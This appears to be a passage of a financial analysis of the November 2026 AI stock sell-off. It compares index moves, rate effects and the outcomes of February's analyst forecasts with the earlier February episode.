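November began with a split like February's. On November 2 the Dow rose while AI shares pulled the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq Composite down, according to Kiplinger's *Dow Rises Amid More Selling for AI Stocks*. The next day, Democrats won both houses of Congress. They had promised to regulate AI more strictly and slow the expansion of data centers, which were unpopular with voters. Shares of companies that build and equip data centers then collapsed, as Scripps News' *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reported on November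 5. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the fall in the S&P 500 at 4.4%.

On Friday, November 13, the Dow rose slightly to 52,347.55, while the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.9%. Consumer staples and energy shares led the market, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026).

The following week was far worse than any in February. Investors had hoped that Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19 would lift AI shares. Anthropic gained 17% on its first day, but on Friday it dropped more than 8% and the whole market fell with it. The French bank BNP Paribas saw "panic selling" that day (Lichtenberg, 2026). The S&P 500 had now fallen for seven days in a row, its longest losing streak since the start of the pandemic in 2020, and the Nasdaq Composite had lost 10% in a week.

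| Close | Dow | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | 48,063 | 6,846 | 23,242 |
| November 13, 2026 | 52,348 | 7,562 | 25,136 |
| November 20 | 48,147 | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| November 23 | 49,595 | 7,237 | 24,090 |
| December 2 | 51,257 | 7,401 | 24,689 |
| December 4 | 50,761 | 7,297 | 24,187 |

The Dow gave little protection in the week to November 20. It lost 8.0%, four-fifths as much as the Nasdaq Composite, and joined the S&P 500 in a correction. From Monday to Thursday the Dow fell more than the Nasdaq, losing 6.2% compared with 5.0%. Those figures come from removing Friday's losses from the weekly totals. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026) gives Friday's losses as 1.9% for the Dow and 5.3% for the Nasdaq.

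Investors were therefore selling most kinds of shares for most of that week, though Friday's figures alone do not show it. In February the S&P 500 never ended a week much more than 2% below its peak.

### The Dow regains 50,000

On Monday, November 23, Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, and the company's shares rose 31.5%. The S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025. The market split again on Tuesday, when the Dow gained 0.85% to close at 50,018.70 while the Nasdaq Composite lost 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026).

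24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops 0.53% While the Dow Closes Above 50,000* (2026) wrongly called this the Dow's first close above 50,000. The Dow first closed above that level on February 6, and it had been more than 2,000 points higher on November 13. In the article's more useful list of the day's biggest movers, the five largest losers were the chipmakers Analog Devices (down 17.3%) and Astera Labs, the server makers Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Dell, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Four of the five largest gainers were drug companies.

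One of those drug companies was Amgen, which had also done much to lift the Dow in February. Its shares rose 5.5% to $473.62, a gain of about $25. That added nearly 150 points to the Dow, more than a third of the day's rise, based on the divisor that S&P Dow Jones Indices set when Alphabet joined. Without Amgen's gain, the index would have finished below 50,000.

The wider market is better evidence of a split than the Dow. Choe (2026), in *Drops for Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market*, reported that much of the rest of Wall Street rose that Tuesday. The Conference Board's measure of consumer confidence had jumped to its highest since January 2025, and several retailers had raised their forecasts for the year.

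Good economic news pointed to higher sales at Best Buy and Nike, but it also made another interest rate increase more likely, which was bad for companies borrowing heavily to build data centers. In January and early February, investors could still hope for both faster growth and lower rates.

The Dow kept rising until Wednesday, December 2, when it closed at 51,257.32 after seven straight gains, its longest run since May 2025. The Nasdaq Composite fell 0.45% that day as investors bought health care and other value shares, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). The German article *Dow Jones steigt sieben Tage in Folge* (2026) had a headline about why investors were fleeing technology shares.

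Over the full seven days, however, the Nasdaq Composite gained 9.2% and the Dow 6.5%. The Nasdaq fell on three of those days, but its 6.5% jump on Monday, November 23 more than offset the losses. After that Monday, the Dow gained 3.4% and the Nasdaq 2.5%, a modest split that falls far short of a flight from technology shares.

The leading sectors also kept changing. On December 1 technology gained 1.7% and health care lost 1.5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). On December 2 health care gained 1.7% and chipmakers fell. Some investors may have been switching between the two groups from day to day, although prices alone cannot establish that.

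Borrowed money probably made the swings larger. Andrew Slimmon of Morgan Stanley Investment Management told Reuters that so many fast-moving investors had cut their technology holdings that they might have to buy them back as prices rose (*Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week*, 2026). A recovery driven by such buying would be weak evidence of what the companies are worth.

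The Dow's run ended on December 3 with a loss of about 100 points. On Friday, December 4, the Dow fell another 396 points to 50,760.79, the S&P 500 fell 1.5% to 7,297.07 and the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.4% to 24,186.78. Even so, an hour before the close, more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling. Nvidia lost 7.8% and CoreWeave about 12%, while the grocer Kroger and the beauty retailer Ulta rose after reporting good results.

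### February and November compared

| | February | November |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New AI tools from Anthropic and others, and larger spending plans at Amazon and Alphabet | Higher interest rates, AI borrowing, the midterm elections and turmoil at Nvidia |
| Shares that fell most | Software, legal publishers, wealth managers, freight brokers | Chipmakers, server makers, companies that rent out AI chips |
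| Shares that rose | Utilities, consumer staples, industrials and, for most of the month, many chipmakers | On split days, drug companies, consumer staples and some retailers |
| Credit conditions | Ten-year Treasury yield near 4.1%; investment-grade spreads narrow, at 75 to 86 basis points | Ten-year yield near 5%; most hyperscalers spending more cash than they generated, and borrowing the rest |
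| Dow and S&P 500 | Dow up 0.2% for the month, S&P 500 down 0.9% | Both in a correction by November 20, then a partial recovery |

The companies that fell hardest in November had been among February's winners because they sell or rent out data center equipment. Anthropic's plug-ins had set off the selling of software shares in February, and in November investors sold Anthropic's own shares too. They fell below their $83 offering price on November 24 but were back at $91.88 by the end of that week.

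On some days in both episodes, health care or consumer staples held up while technology fell. This doesn't prove that the causes were the same, because investors who want less risk usually sell what has recently risen most and buy companies with steady sales, whatever has worried them.

### From software to chips and debt

By November, chips and the financing of AI had largely replaced software as the main source of fear. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) argues that investors were judging how companies pay for AI rather than AI itself. It cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers. The bank also cited forecasts that the largest American technology companies could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030.

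Nvidia's results fit this argument. In November the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, 70% more than it had reported in February, and its shares fell 23% that week. Demand for chips was still growing, but investors had reason to doubt whether Nvidia's customers could keep paying for them, since those customers now depended on lenders.

Nvidia's own troubles explain only part of the fall. Its shares recovered all of that week's loss on the day Huang returned, while the S&P 500 recovered only half of its own. If Nvidia still had the 7% weight in the S&P 500 that it had in March, its 23% fall accounted for about 1.6 percentage points of the index's 8.6% loss, and other companies accounted for more than four-fifths of it.

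Interest rates are a better explanation, though not because of the hyperscalers' interest bills. The ten-year yield was about 0.9 percentage points higher in early December than in mid-February. On the $305 billion of AI-related bonds that the Bank of England expected the hyperscalers to issue in 2026, that increase would add less than $3 billion a year in interest, far less than the market value these companies lost in a few hours.

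Rates have a larger effect on the price investors will pay for future profits. In the earlier example of a $25 share with expected growth of 5%, raising the return investors require from 9% to 9.9% lowers the value by 18%. The same increase lowers the value of a share with expected growth of 2% by 11%. Higher rates should therefore hurt Nvidia more than a maker of household goods, as they did.

But interest rates do not explain why the fall came in November. The Federal Reserve raised them in September, and the S&P 500 still set a record in October. The elections, the resignation at Nvidia and Anthropic's debut in November each gave investors a reason to reconsider prices that already depended on low interest rates. Maximilian Bong-Maurer, a strategist at Allianz, attributed the decline in late November to a reassessment of growth and interest rates rather than to weaker businesses.

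That became harder to maintain on December 4, after The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running nearly 20% below its goal for the quarter. At the end of November the company was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier. Shares of SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day's trading in Tokyo, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

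A shortfall at OpenAI matters to many other companies because OpenAI is a large customer. Its contracts with Microsoft alone were worth about $280 billion in January, more than five years of OpenAI's revenue at the November rate. The contracts run for years, and OpenAI may well grow enough to meet them, but its growth had stalled for two months after a muted response to its latest model.

Investors still feared for software companies. On December 1 shares of the security company Rubrik fell more than 13% and those of Okta, which manages logins, fell 4.6%. Both companies had reported better results than analysts expected, but their forecasts disappointed investors. These were losses at individual companies, however, and the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.3% that day.

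In February UBS had warned that the harm AI did to software companies could end up cutting off funding for AI. Lenders and investors did become more worried about AI's funding by November, but the hyperscalers' own spending and rising interest rates caused that worry, without a wave of software defaults.

November also looked more like a bursting AI bubble than February did, because this time chipmakers' shares were among those that fell furthest. But forecast capital spending was still enormous, hyperscalers could still sell bonds, and Anthropic had just completed the largest stock market debut in history. By early December there was strong evidence of a sharp fall in AI share prices but only weak evidence of a collapse in AI investment.

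### February's forecasts and later prices

The table compares the main forecasts investors and analysts made in February with what happened. The latest available data are from December 4 for the large indexes and November 25 for the Russell 2000.

| Forecast in February | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 will finish the year around 7,700 (UBS) | Above 7,678 at its October record, 7,297 on December 4 | Needs a 5.5% rise by the end of December |
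| Small companies will beat the giants (Hartnett) | From February 6 to November 25, Russell 2000 up 1.3%, S&P 500 up 3.6% | Right until the summer, wrong by November |
| Lower interest rates will help more sectors to rise (UBS) | Federal Reserve raised rates in September; ten-year yield up from 4.10% to 5.02% | Wrong about rates |
| AI spending will use up nearly all of the hyperscalers' cash flow (UBS, Hartnett) | Free cash flow negative at most of them | Right, and too cautious |
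| Technology will reward patient investors better than consumer staples (Buchbinder) | Nasdaq Composite up 6.7% from February 27 to December 4, Dow up 3.6% | Partly supported |
| Gold will peak near $6,200 an ounce (average of fund managers) | About $3,938 on November 3 | Far off by November |

How close the S&P 500 was to UBS's forecast of 7,700 depended heavily on the date. On November 13 the index was less than 2% short, but one week later it needed to rise more than 11% to get there. UBS had expected almost all of the gain to come from higher profits, and profits did grow faster than analysts forecast in the spring. But investors later paid less for each dollar of profit, partly because interest rates rose, while UBS had expected them to fall.

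Hartnett's advice to buy small domestic companies and bet against the largest ones earned money for several months. The Russell 2000's year-to-date lead over the S&P 500 grew from about six percentage points on February 6, when reporters quoted the advice, to more than 12 at the end of June. By November 25 it had shrunk to four. The S&P 500 is only a rough substitute for his list of the largest companies, so his clients' results may have been better or worse.

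His political argument did better than the trade. He had expected the Trump administration to pressure the technology giants and other large companies before the elections. Politics did hurt technology shares in November, but the pressure came from voters who disliked data centers and from the Democrats they elected.

UBS was right about cash flow when it downgraded technology shares in February, but the downgrade did not work out well. The hyperscalers then spent more cash than they generated, yet the Nasdaq Composite rose slightly more than the S&P 500 between the end of February and December 4. For most of that time, Amazon's capital spending was revenue for companies such as Nvidia, which is also in the technology sector, so an investor who sold the whole sector because of that spending also sold the companies that received it.

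It is too early to judge Charlie McElligott's warning of weak returns after extreme dispersion, because his measure covers a full year. On December 4, the S&P 500 was about 7% higher than in mid-February. To match the median loss of 1.3% in his earlier cases, it would have to fall to about 6,730 by mid-February 2027. The index came within 3% of that level on November 20.

Several commentators had treated the Dow's first close above 50,000 as evidence that the market's gains were spreading beyond technology. Ten months later, the index was 1.3% above that close. It had been more than 6% above that level at its later record and almost 4% below it on November 20.
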